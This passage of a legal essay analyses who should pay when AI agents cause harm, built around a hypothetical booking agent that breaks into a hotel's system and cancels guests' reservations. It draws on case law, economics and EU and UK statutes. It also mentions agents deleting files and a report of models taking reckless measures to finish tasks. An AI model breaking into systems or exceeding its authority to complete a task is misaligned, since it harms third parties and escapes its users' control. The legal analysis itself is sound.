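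This reasoning helps the travel firm less than it might seem. An AI agent has no fees, insurance or other clients, so if courts treated agents as workers, it would resemble a clerk more than Dr Bates. The provider, however, is in business on its own account, so the firm could argue that it bought a service from an independent company, as Barclays did when it had its windows cleaned.

In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court reversed an award of £62,000 in damages to a woman raped by an elder of her congregation. The court accepted that the elder's role was akin to employment, because the organisation assigned his work, the work was integral to its aims, and it could appoint and remove him within a hierarchy. But it found that the rape was not closely enough connected with anything the organisation had authorised him to do. He was abusing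 a friendship at the time, not acting as an elder. His position explained why she was still his friend, but the court did not think that was enough. It also rejected the organisation's greater wealth as a reason to extend liability.

The close-connection requirement would matter for AI agents because they can stray from their tasks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines an agent that a user sends to buy party supplies, but that starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds them. He thinks a court would have to strain to hold anyone vicariously liable for that. The hotel break-in is easier to connect to the agent's task, since the agent did it to get the rooms.

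The High Court of Australia went furthest in *Bird v DP* (2024), where it refused, by six votes to one, to extend vicarious liability to relationships akin to employment (Foster, *HCA on Vicarious Liability of bishop for priests*, 2024). A man had sued the Catholic diocese of Ballarat because Bryan Coffey, an assistant priest there, had abused him as a child. Both sides accepted that Coffey was not an employee. *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025) contrasts the decision with the law in England, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore, where relationships akin to employment can be enough for vicarious liability.

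*Bird* narrows vicarious liability, but it is awkward for supporters of the control test. A bishop has great authority over an assistant priest, so if control created liability, the diocese would have been an obvious party to hold liable. According to Lander & Rogers' *The High Court affirms vicarious liability is limited to employment relationships*, the court warned against inferring vicarious liability from fault or risk, including control, because the doctrine attributes liability rather than finding fault. Control helps to show who is an employee, but vicarious liability depends on employment. The three cases therefore show that benefiting from someone's work is not enough for vicarious liability, but not that control is enough.

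### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists have a better explanation of why control should matter. In their 1972 article *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff compared two ways of deciding who bears the cost of an accident.

American negligence law often uses a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A court applying the formula must make this comparison itself, after the accident, with whatever figures the parties supply. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court ask only which party was in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and "to act on that decision once it is made". That party, the cheapest cost avoider, bears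 the loss whether or not any precaution was worth taking.

Suppose a provider's customers run 10 million hotel bookings a year on its model, and one in 200,000 leads to a break-in that does $2 million of harm. That makes 50 break-ins and $100 million of harm a year. Extra training would cost $30 million and prevent 40 of the break-ins, avoiding $80 million of harm. Paying staff $12 to watch each of the travel firm's 50,000 bookings would cost $600,000, which is more than the $500,000 of harm expected from them. So the provider should pay for the training, but the firm should not pay for the staff. A court would need all these numbers to apply Hand's formula, but to apply Calabresi and Hirschoff's test it would need to know only that the provider can learn from failures across all its customers and can change the model, while the firm sees little beyond its own bookings.

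Their test covers more than who was steering. It requires both knowledge of the danger and the power to act on that knowledge. When a car's brakes fail, the driver is holding the wheel, but the carmaker knew how the brakes worked and could have built better ones. In the hotel case, the employee who typed the instruction came closest to steering and could have stopped the agent, but knew least about the danger and had no idea there was a reason to stop it. An outside safety researcher might know that the model breaks into websites but cannot change it.

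The answer can also depend on the precaution. Only the travel firm knows whether a client really needs a room in a sold-out hotel, so it is best placed to decide whether to attempt the booking. If a free repair for the flaw in the booking system had been available for a year, the hotel might be the cheapest cost avoider and bear its own loss. The 1972 article mostly concerns a choice between an injurer and a victim. Having four candidates and several precautions makes the court's task much harder, though probably still easier than calculating the costs and benefits.

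The two arguments for the control test lead to different results when prevention costs more than it saves. Suppose the extra training would have cost $90 million and saved only $80 million. The provider would be right not to buy it, yet under Calabresi and Hirschoff's rule it would pay for the break-ins anyway. The rule works because the provider bears the whole cost either way, so it has a reason to decide correctly. Holmes would have called this liability unfair to a careful company. But the provider could have prevented the harm and decided that the price was too high, so it is hardly like someone made to pay for damage done by lightning.

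### Judging the developer's conduct

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would keep negligence as the main rule for companies that develop general-purpose models. He argues mainly that these companies keep only part of the value their models create, so if they had to pay for all the harm, they would hold back capabilities that do more good than harm.

He gives the example of a user who asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. The company cannot dictate the model's answer, but it has substantial control over it through the training examples and the written principles that guide training. If the company must pay whenever someone uses the answer to hurt themselves, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if its decision to let the model answer was unjustified.

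Weil and Shavell's reply is to impose strict liability and subsidise the useful activity separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not weaken the company's incentive to suppress the risky answer. To change that, a subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and he doubts that any government could run one.

He also uses control to limit who pays. If a university carelessly adapts a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, he thinks the university may be liable, but the original developer should not be unless it had reason to suspect the university would be careless. A general-purpose model can be modified in too many ways for its maker to foresee or insure against.

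Under vicarious liability, he argues, a court would have to ask whether the model behaved reasonably, when it should ask whether the company did. A company worried about misuse of a hacking capability could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it could check users' identities before granting access. If it were liable for the model's "negligence", it would have a reason to prefer the training even where identity checks worked better. Judging an agent against a careful human clerk also becomes circular once most clerks use the same model. And when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, the model no longer acts on the company's behalf, so the company could be liable for a reckless release in negligence but not vicariously.

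Negligence law also has a serious gap, because American courts generally recognise no duty to take care to avoid causing a stranger purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on an audit report that accountants had prepared negligently, and could not recover. Much of the hotel's $2 million is the cost of rehousing guests and closing a system for repairs, so a court might dismiss the claim before looking at anyone's testing. Ramakrishnan would have courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a legal person did them, such as breaking into a booking system. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour itself when a model malfunctions this plainly.

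Ramakrishnan's argument about lost benefits is strongest for information that people can use well or badly. It is much weaker for the break-in, because a provider that trained its booking agent not to cancel strangers' reservations would deprive its customers of very little. He largely accepts this. He thinks strict liability for clear malfunctions would avoid most of his objections, since such a malfunction is already good evidence of negligence. He also concedes that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models, and he wants regulators to oversee that work.

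Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), agree that courts can usually judge a company's conduct or the design of its product without knowing how the AI reached its decision. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute, depending on the use and the kind of harm, and they think choosing among these is a harder problem than the opacity of AI.

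### Moving liability as autonomy grows

If control justifies liability, who should pay may change as an agent needs less supervision. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the German think tank Interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, liability begins to move to the developers and to the companies that build the model into a working agent. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and the developers and providers bear more of the liability.

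They borrow the idea from British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. They expect the change to encourage developers to build approval steps for risky actions, records of the agent's decisions and emergency overrides.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a car's level of automation is largely fixed at the factory, while an agent's depends on its settings. The same model can ask before every click for one customer and run unattended for a week for another. If the travel firm turned off the approval steps to save time, it chose to give up control, and moving liability to the provider would reward that choice. The scale also measures how much control the user has lost, but not which upstream company has gained it. It would be more useful for courts to ask who chose the level.

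Zhang and Xu (2026) would instead make each party responsible for the risks it is in the best position to "prevent, monitor, or control". Their paper, *Delegation Rights*, is an economic model of who should decide whether an AI agent may operate a user's account on a website: the website, the user or an independent certifier. The company supplying the agent would be responsible for actions beyond the user's authority and for missing logs, the website for negligent login security, the user for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding warnings, and the certifier for grossly negligent reviews.

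In the hotel case, this would put most of the responsibility on whoever supplied the agent, though the hotel might answer for its weak system. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their model does not derive the allocation, so it is only a reasonable proposal. The words "prevent, monitor, or control" also leave a difficulty, because the provider could best have prevented the break-in through training, the operator could best have noticed it under way, and the principle does not rank the two.

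### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 puts a version of the control test into law. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and causes damage, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet, so a model provider can be a manufacturer. If an operator builds the model into an agent, both companies may be liable. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

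Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it put the product into circulation. That made sense for products like kettles, which don't change after they are sold, but a model provider can alter its product every week. Under the new Directive, a manufacturer loses this defence if the defect came from an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. "Manufacturer's control" covers supplying a component, update or modification, agreeing to someone else doing so, or merely being able to supply updates. A provider that runs the model on its own computers may therefore remain responsible for as long as it offers the service. It can still plead that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but the relevant time now lasts until its control ends.

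Control can also pass to someone who modifies the product. Anyone who makes a substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment, it alters the product's performance, purpose or type, and it creates or increases a danger. An operator that downloaded a model, removed its training against hacking and offered it as a booking agent would probably become a manufacturer, but the travel firm, which only used the agent it was sold, would not.

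The hotel would still get nothing under the Directive. Article 5 gives the right to compensation to natural persons, and the hotel is a company. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own.

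These limits exclude many of the harms that office and shopping agents are likely to cause. The guests who lost their rooms are natural persons, but they lost only a booking and some money. The gym customer whom Andrew's agent reportedly removed from a waitlist has no claim, and neither does a freelancer whose client files an agent deletes. A family whose photographs an agent deletes may have a claim, and so may someone injured in a fire started by an agent that runs a house. Businesses harmed by agents will have to rely on contract, national tort law or their own insurance.

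### When nobody is steering

All of this assumes that somebody has control. Matthias, in the article that introduced the term "responsibility gap", argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they understand how it will behave and can influence it. A machine that learns from experience may do things its makers could not have predicted, and then nobody meets that condition. The hotel case seems to fit, because the agent found and used the flaw, perhaps within seconds, and nobody at the three companies knew until it was over.

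In practice people tend to blame whoever was nearest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and the system's reputation survives. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but had not correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed the job, which was to watch a car that almost never needed help.

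A crude control test would repeat this mistake with AI agents. Suppose the travel firm has an employee click "approve" on 300 agent actions a day. The employee formally controls each action but has only about a minute and a half to examine it, and probably doesn't know what an attack on a booking system looks like. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test avoids the mistake, because a person without time or information is poorly placed to weigh the risk.

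The best reply to Matthias is that control at the moment of harm is only one kind of control. Someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day cannot steer the sparks, but chose the day and the place. The provider chose how to train and test the model, and whether to release it. The operator chose which tools the agent could use and what it could do without asking, and the travel firm chose the task and gave the agent access. Darapaneni and colleagues express this as a formula in which expected harm is the probability of failure multiplied by the value at risk, the agent's authority to act, and how far a failure spreads before someone catches it. They offer it as a way of thinking and have not fitted it to data, but it shows that companies can reduce harm without making the model more predictable. If the operator's software had let the agent change only reservations in the firm's own name, the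 other guests would probably have kept their rooms.

Negligence law asks whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable, not whether the company could have predicted the exact event. Developers already know that models sometimes break rules to finish a job. Ramakrishnan quotes a May 2026 report by the evaluation group METR, in which AI companies themselves described models taking "reckless excessive measures" to complete a difficult task set by a user. This supports Calo's point that foreseeability is becoming easier to prove.

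The reply is weaker for a model that anyone can download, because after release the provider can no longer monitor it, correct every copy or withdraw it. The case against the provider then depends almost entirely on the decision to release the model. The reply is also weaker for a kind of harm that no developer has seen before. A negligence rule would leave that loss with the hotel, but Calabresi and Hirschoff's test could still assign it to the provider if the provider was best placed to look for the danger.

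## Duties that cannot be handed to someone else

Under the benefit and control tests, a court works back from an accident to the party that profited from the activity or could have prevented the harm. Sometimes a court can start instead with a duty that the defendant owed the victim before the accident. If the law makes a company responsible for doing a job carefully, the company can hire a contractor to do it, and usually does, but it must compensate the victim if the contractor is careless. Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty, which is a little misleading because the company can delegate the work but not the liability.

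A non-delegable duty is an exception to the rule that customers are not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. Foster (2026), in *Non-delegable duty and intentional torts*, describes it as a way to impose strict liability for others' wrongs. That is right for the company that hired the contractor, since its own care is no defence. But somebody must still have done the work carelessly or committed a deliberate wrong, so the duty is narrower than the strict liability of a tiger owner, who can be liable when nobody was at fault.

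### The repaired brakes

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California Supreme Court case, Ramona Rath's brakes failed and her car hit Kathleen Maloney's, which had stopped at a traffic light. Three months earlier, a mechanic named Peter Evanchik had overhauled the brakes and fitted a hydraulic hose so badly that the hose rubbed against a wheel and eventually burst. Another mechanic would have spotted the problem, but Rath could not have, and the brakes gave no warning.

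Chief Justice Roger Traynor refused to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures. He worried about cases in which one car's brakes and another's stoplight both failed, or a pedestrian tripped on bad pavement and made a driver swerve into oncoming traffic. It was not obvious who should be strictly liable to whom in such cases, and he thought only the legislature could work out a full scheme. The same problem would arise if the hotel's own AI agent had helped the travel firm's agent to get in.

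Traynor held that Rath's duty to take care of her brakes was non-delegable. She was therefore liable for the bad work of her mechanic, Evanchik, and the court ordered a new trial on the amount of damages only. Traynor reasoned that the owner gets the main benefit of the car, chooses the mechanic, can insist on one with enough money to pay, can demand an indemnity (a promise to reimburse her), and can insure. This combines the benefit test with a weak form of the control test, because Rath controlled who repaired the brakes but not how.

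In another brake case, the California Supreme Court (1968) let a car owner try to prove that the defect existed before he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection would not have found it. If he proved both, neither he nor his mechanics had been careless, so he had not breached his duty. The travel firm could make the same argument if neither a careful provider nor a careful operator had found the model's tendency to break into websites.

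Traynor relied on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of US tort law. The main non-delegable duties in it fall into three groups:

- **Dangerous work.** Section 416 applies when someone hires a contractor for work that is likely to create an unreasonable risk of bodily harm without special precautions. Section 423 applies to activities that threaten death or serious injury unless someone carefully maintains the equipment.
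- **Duties under a statute.** Under section 424, a person whom a statute or regulation requires to provide "specified safeguards or precautions" is liable if a contractor fails to provide them.
- **Premises.** Section 422 concerns a landowner's duty to keep property reasonably safe, and section 425 extends similar liability to businesses that open their premises to the public.

Rath's brakes came under both section 423 and section 424, because California's Vehicle Code required brakes that could stop and hold the car.

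The travel firm resembles Rath in that it benefits from the agent and chose the supplier. But a break-in to a booking system threatens money, not physical safety, so the dangerous-work rules do not fit. No obvious equivalent of the Vehicle Code's rule on brakes applies to the firm, and the premises duties protect people who come onto the defendant's property. It is also much harder for a firm with 30 employees to get an indemnity from a model provider than for a motorist to choose another garage.

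The Restatement's rules could easily cover other deployers. For example, a landlord might use an AI agent to sort tenants' repair requests, and the agent might close a report of a loose stair rail as a duplicate. If a tenant then falls, the landlord cannot avoid liability by blaming the software company, provided the tenant can show that somebody's carelessness left the rail unrepaired.

### Lord Sumption's five features

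English courts look at the relationship between the defendant and the victim to decide whether a duty can be handed to someone else. In the UK Supreme Court case *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The council ran the school, but a contractor, Beryl Stopford, had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. Nobody claimed that the council was vicariously liable for them, so the court had to decide whether the council had its own duty to ensure that the lesson was taught with care.

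Lord Sumption held that it had. Leaving aside cases about hazards and highways, he identified five features of the situations in which a non-delegable duty arises:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection, such as a prisoner or a care-home resident.
2. The claimant and the defendant already had a relationship that put the claimant in the defendant's custody or care. Because of it, the defendant had a positive duty to protect the claimant, beyond the ordinary duty not to cause foreseeable harm.
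3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty, whether personally, through employees or through outsiders.
4. The defendant has delegated to a third party a function that is an integral part of the duty, along with the care and control of the claimant that go with it.
5. The third party was careless in performing that function itself, and not in some side matter.

The pupil met the first four conditions. Swimming was part of the curriculum, it took place in school hours, and neither she nor her parents had any say in who taught her. The parties still disputed whether the teacher and lifeguard had been careless, so the case went back to the lower court.

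The essential element of these duties, in Lord Sumption's view, is the defendant's control over the claimant. The contractor usually controls the place where the injury happens, and Lord Sumption wrote that the defendant is liable "in spite of the fact that he may have none" of that control. A school tells children where to go and what to do, so it must answer for anyone to whom it lends this authority.

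He also limited the duty to functions that the defendant has to perform itself. In an earlier case, a council hired a taxi firm to take children to school, and the driver was careless. The council was not liable, because its duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport.

### Foster parents and priests

The UK Supreme Court decided *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017) on that distinction. The council had taken a seven-year-old girl into care and placed her with two sets of foster parents over the next three years. The first foster mother was violent towards her, and the second foster father sexually abused her. The council had chosen and supervised the foster parents with reasonable care.

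Lord Reed asked whether the council itself had to provide her daily care, or only to arrange and monitor it. Under the Child Care Act 1980, a council could "discharge" its duty to accommodate a child by placing the child with foster parents. He concluded that the council had performed its duty by making the placement and had not delegated it. He was also concerned that a broader duty would apply when a council reasonably let a child stay with her own parents. The council would then be liable if the parents harmed her, and might hesitate to allow stays that were good for the child.

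The girl, by then an adult, won anyway, because the UK Supreme Court held by four votes to one that the council was vicariously liable for the foster parents. Lord Reed said that non-delegable duty and vicarious liability have different purposes, and that a claimant who fails on one may succeed on the other.

The reverse happened in the High Court of Australia's *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), which concerned a priest who had sexually assaulted a 13-year-old boy in a presbytery in 1969. The victim accepted that his vicarious liability claim against the priest's diocese had to fail because *Bird* had confined vicarious liability to employment. The court nevertheless held the diocese liable for breach of a non-delegable duty, by five votes to two according to the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026).

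The majority's test requires the defendant to have undertaken "the care, supervision or control of the person or property of another", or to be in a position where it assumes a particular responsibility for their safety. The court also overturned the part of its 2003 ruling in *New South Wales v Lepore* that excluded intentional crimes. Lord Reed had taken the same view of deliberate wrongs in *Armes*. This matters for AI agents because a rule limited to careless accidents might have freed a deployer from liability whenever its agent did something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as a break-in.

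### The hotel and the patient

The hotel's case has almost none of Lord Sumption's features. The hotel is a business with its own booking system and security staff or suppliers, and it does not depend on the travel firm to protect it. Even if the two companies had traded for years, the firm would have had only an ordinary duty not to cause harm, and perhaps not even that for purely financial loss. The firm's clients are in a better position because, unlike the hotel, they have a contract with the firm, and a company that contracts to do work is normally taken to promise that it will be done carefully, whoever does it.

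The hotel could try to rely on the cases about hazardous work, which do protect strangers. Its best authority is probably *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), in which fire spread from the defendant's property and damaged goods stored next door. The High Court of Australia held that someone who controls premises and allows a dangerous activity there owes a non-delegable duty to people outside, who have no control over it. The hotel could argue that the travel firm deployed a dangerous agent. But the fire case concerned land and physical damage, and the hotel had more control than a neighbour facing a fire, since it could have repaired its own system. Lord Sumption was also sceptical of these cases. He thought many rested on arbitrary distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary hazards, and he said that the degree of risk alone cannot make a duty non-delegable.

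A hospital patient is in a much stronger position. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent adjust insulin doses overnight, and the agent gives one patient far too much. The patient depends on the hospital, is in its care and has no say in how it runs the ward. Giving the right dose is also part of the treatment the hospital undertook to provide. A school could similarly be liable if it used an agent to check who may collect each child and the agent released a child to a stranger. It would probably not be liable for a homework app it had only recommended to parents.

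The main difficulty is finding a careless third party. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a worker lost the sight of an eye when a badly made tool splintered. The House of Lords held that his employer, which had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness. Parliament reversed that result for employees in 1969, but not for patients or pupils. If a court treated the insulin agent as a tool the hospital had bought, the patient might have to prove that the hospital was careless in choosing or checking it. If the court treated the agent's supplier as doing part of the hospital's job, the hospital would also be liable for the supplier's carelessness.

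The patient could also rely on Lord Browne-Wilkinson's statement, quoted by Lord Sumption in *Woodland*, that a hospital can be liable for a negligent act by a member of staff "whether or not" that person has broken a separate duty to the patient. On this approach, it would not matter that an AI agent has no duties of its own, and a court could ask whether the treatment met the standard the hospital owed. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson was talking about human staff, and applying his words to software would be a significant extension.

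If courts extended these duties to cover AI agents, the duties would work well for long chains of agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks whether an AI agent may delegate part of its task to other agents, human or AI. A patient would not need to know the answer, because the hospital would owe the patient careful treatment whether one agent chose the dose or passed the question through 40 others.

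### An airline's chatbot and a hiring vendor

The Solicitors Journal finds no decided case directly on liability for AI agents. Two disputes about other AI systems come close to the question of delegation.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot case described earlier, Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the airline's website where the airline explained that it did not give the discount after travel. The airline refused the refund and argued that Moffatt should have checked that page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. It held the airline responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

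The tribunal found the airline itself negligent without invoking a non-delegable duty. The practical result was similar, since it made no difference who had built the chatbot. But Moffatt was a customer asking the airline about its own fares, so he had the kind of prior relationship that the hotel lacks. The tribunal's rulings also do not bind other courts.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court considered whether the company that receives the delegated work can be liable too. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and none of them hired him. He sued Workday and not the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for Northern California, allowed the case to proceed. US laws against job discrimination apply to an employer's "agents", meaning people or companies acting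 for it. She reasoned that Workday could be one if employers had handed it the traditional task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The possible agent under this theory was Workday, a company that can be ordered to pay, although Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the ruling as treating the AI system as the employer's agent.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Mobley could then invite other applicants to join, though Workday could argue later that their situations were too different, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, a law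 firm on the case.

Workday then argued that the federal age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, which is when a practice disadvantages older people, whether or not anyone intended it to. HR Dive reported that Lin rejected the argument. She also refused to dismiss claims under California law in June 2026, and in early July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings are all preliminary, and none decided whether the software discriminated.

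Under Lin's theory, an employer stays responsible for its own hiring, and the vendor that does the screening may become responsible as well. A non-delegable duty does not by itself extend liability to the vendor. Lin's theory would be hard to apply to the travel firm's provider because it depends on the word "agent" in particular statutes, and general tort law has no equivalent rule for the hotel to use. Workday also sold software designed for hiring, whereas the provider sold a general model that the operator built into a booking agent, so the operator looks more like Workday.

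### Would a duty on the provider work?

When a non-delegable duty applies to harm by an AI agent, it usually falls on the deployer, who treats the patient or teaches the child. The model provider is in the position of Rath's mechanic, and pays only if the deployer can recover from it or the victim has a separate claim against it. Lord Blackburn described the same arrangement in 1883, in a case about a builder who had damaged a neighbour's house. The owner who hired the builder was liable to the neighbour but could bargain for an indemnity from the builder.

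Recourse may give the provider very little reason to improve its model. In the earlier example, $30 million of extra training would have prevented 40 of the 50 break-ins a year on one provider's model. Suppose every travel firm had to pay its hotel in full, but its contract let it recover only $100,000 from the provider for each break-in. The training would save the provider only $4 million, so it would not spend the $30 million, although the training would prevent $80 million of harm.

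Traynor valued non-delegable duties partly because they help ensure that there is a defendant who can pay. A small travel firm serves that purpose poorly, and the provider would serve it much better. To put a duty on the provider, lawmakers would have to decide what it covers, who owes it and who can sue.

The duty could sensibly cover the jobs that only the provider can do: testing whether the model breaks into systems to finish a task, training it not to, looking for the behaviour across all its customers, and correcting it. Making the duty non-delegable would matter when the provider paid an outside laboratory to test the model or a contractor to prepare the training data, because the provider would then be in breach if they were careless. The provider would already be vicariously liable for its own employees' carelessness. The hotel would gain more from the provider owing a duty to strangers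 at all, and from that duty covering financial loss.

The rule on brakes worked in *Maloney* because a court could tell whether a car's brakes would stop and hold it. A statute requiring a "safe" model would be much harder to apply. Lawmakers could instead set more specific requirements, for example that a provider be able to halt an agent running on its own computers, or test for unauthorised access before release and correct what it finds. But specific rules go out of date, and AI models change much faster than brakes.

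The provider's share of the duty should depend on how it offers the model. A provider that runs the model on its own computers processes every step the agent takes, so it can reasonably be responsible for monitoring as well as training. One that publishes its model for download would owe a duty only for the work it did before release, and a company that retrains the downloaded model would owe the duty for whatever it changed. The operator would be responsible for the agent's permissions and records, and the deployer for the choice of task.

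The EU already imposes a kind of upstream duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage systemic and cybersecurity risks. According to the Solicitors Journal, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since 2 August 2026. But fines go to public funds, so the hotel would still have to find its own claim for compensation.

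An American court could follow *Maloney* and use a public safety statute as the basis for a private claim, unless the statute ruled that out. But section 424 protects only the people the safety rule is meant to protect. If lawmakers wrote the rule to prevent mass casualties, the section would probably not protect a hotel that lost $2 million.

The strongest objection to a broad duty on the provider comes from *Armes*. If the provider had to ensure that every customer used its model carefully, it would be liable for the carelessness of thousands of businesses it did not know, much as the council would have been liable for the conduct of relatives and babysitters. Careless customers would have less reason to improve, and the provider might withdraw useful features from careful ones. A duty confined to the provider's own testing, training and monitoring avoids most of these problems. It would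 also leave the hotel without a claim against the provider if the break-in happened only because the travel firm had switched off a safeguard.

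## Statutes and bills that decide in advance who pays

A legislature could spare the hotel the argument about whose duty it was to prevent the break-in by naming one party that must pay anyone an AI agent harms, and letting that party recover from the others afterwards. Lawyers call this channelling. Lawmakers have used it for decades where many companies might share the blame for an accident and the victims have no relationship with any of them.

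Lawmakers still need a reason for choosing one party over another, and the reasons they give do not always match the party they choose.

### Reactors, tankers and self-driving cars

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for nuclear damage whether or not it was careless, and nobody else is liable to the victims. The operator is whoever the national authorities have licensed or recognised as such, so a farmer with contaminated land does not need to know which valve failed or who made it. A country may cap the operator's liability, and the operator must carry insurance or other financial security. It can recover what it pays from someone else only if a contract expressly allows that, or if an individual meant to cause the damage.

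The operator runs the plant and sells the electricity, so the benefit test and the control test both support making it liable. But the control test would also point to the company that designed the reactor, which the conventions protect from claims. The official commentary on the Paris Convention gives practical reasons for this protection. Having a single defendant avoids complicated lawsuits between companies, and if every supplier had to insure against the same accident, they would use up the small amount of insurance available. American manufacturers had also been unwilling to export reactors to Europe without such protection.

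This protection held after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The plant's operator, Tepco, has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation. When claimants sued the reactor suppliers, General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because Japanese law also channels liability to the operator. By contrast, a 2010 Indian statute let a plant's operator recover compensation from a supplier of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers largely stayed away, and India repealed the statute in December 2025.

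If a law on AI agents copied the conventions and treated the travel firm like the plant operator, the model's provider would owe the hotel nothing, even if the provider had never tested whether its model broke into websites.

For oil spills, governments use both tests in turn. The 1992 Civil Liability Convention replaced a 1969 treaty prompted by the wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall. It makes a ship's registered owner pay for oil pollution regardless of fault, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship. Owners of all but small tankers must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Victims cannot sue the crew, the manager or the charterer (the company hiring the ship) unless the party they sue caused the damage deliberately or recklessly. The owner can still seek to recover the money from others.

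If the loss exceeds the tanker owner's liability limit, or the owner cannot pay, an international fund pays next, up to a combined total of somewhat under $300 million. Some countries have joined a further fund with a higher ceiling. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. The owner is liable because it is responsible for the ship, while a refinery contributes because it benefits from the trade, even though it did not control the tanker.

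Courts have not always enforced the limits on whom victims may sue. The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, and in 2012 France's highest court upheld the liability of the oil company Total, which did not own the ship. Total had vetted the ship before using it, and the court considered the company's conduct reckless.

A similar scheme for AI agents might make the deployer's insurer pay the hotel up to a limit and have a fund, financed by a levy on model providers, pay the rest. The hotel could count on its $2 million, but a flat levy would do little for safety. Suppose the fund pays for every break-in, and the provider in the earlier example, whose customers' agents cause 50 break-ins a year, sells a quarter of the agent tasks that the levy covers. Its $30 million of extra training would save the fund $80 million a year. The provider's own levy would fall by only a quarter of that,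 $20 million, so it would not do the training. If the levy were based on each provider's own record of break-ins, this provider's levy would fall by the full $80 million.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes an accident in Great Britain while lawfully driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures, even if nobody is shown to be at fault. The insurer can then claim against anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. It can exclude or limit its liability to a policyholder who altered the software against the policy's terms, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety.

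Parliament chose the insurer because every car already needed insurance and because an injured cyclist should not have to sue a software company. Neither benefit nor control explains that choice, since the insurer neither profits from the journey nor runs the car. The two tests help explain who bears the cost afterwards. The car's owner gets the use of the car and pays the premium, and because the manufacturer controls the software, the insurer can try to recover the money from it. To do that, the insurer has to prove negligence or a defect under ordinary law, which the cyclist did not have to do.

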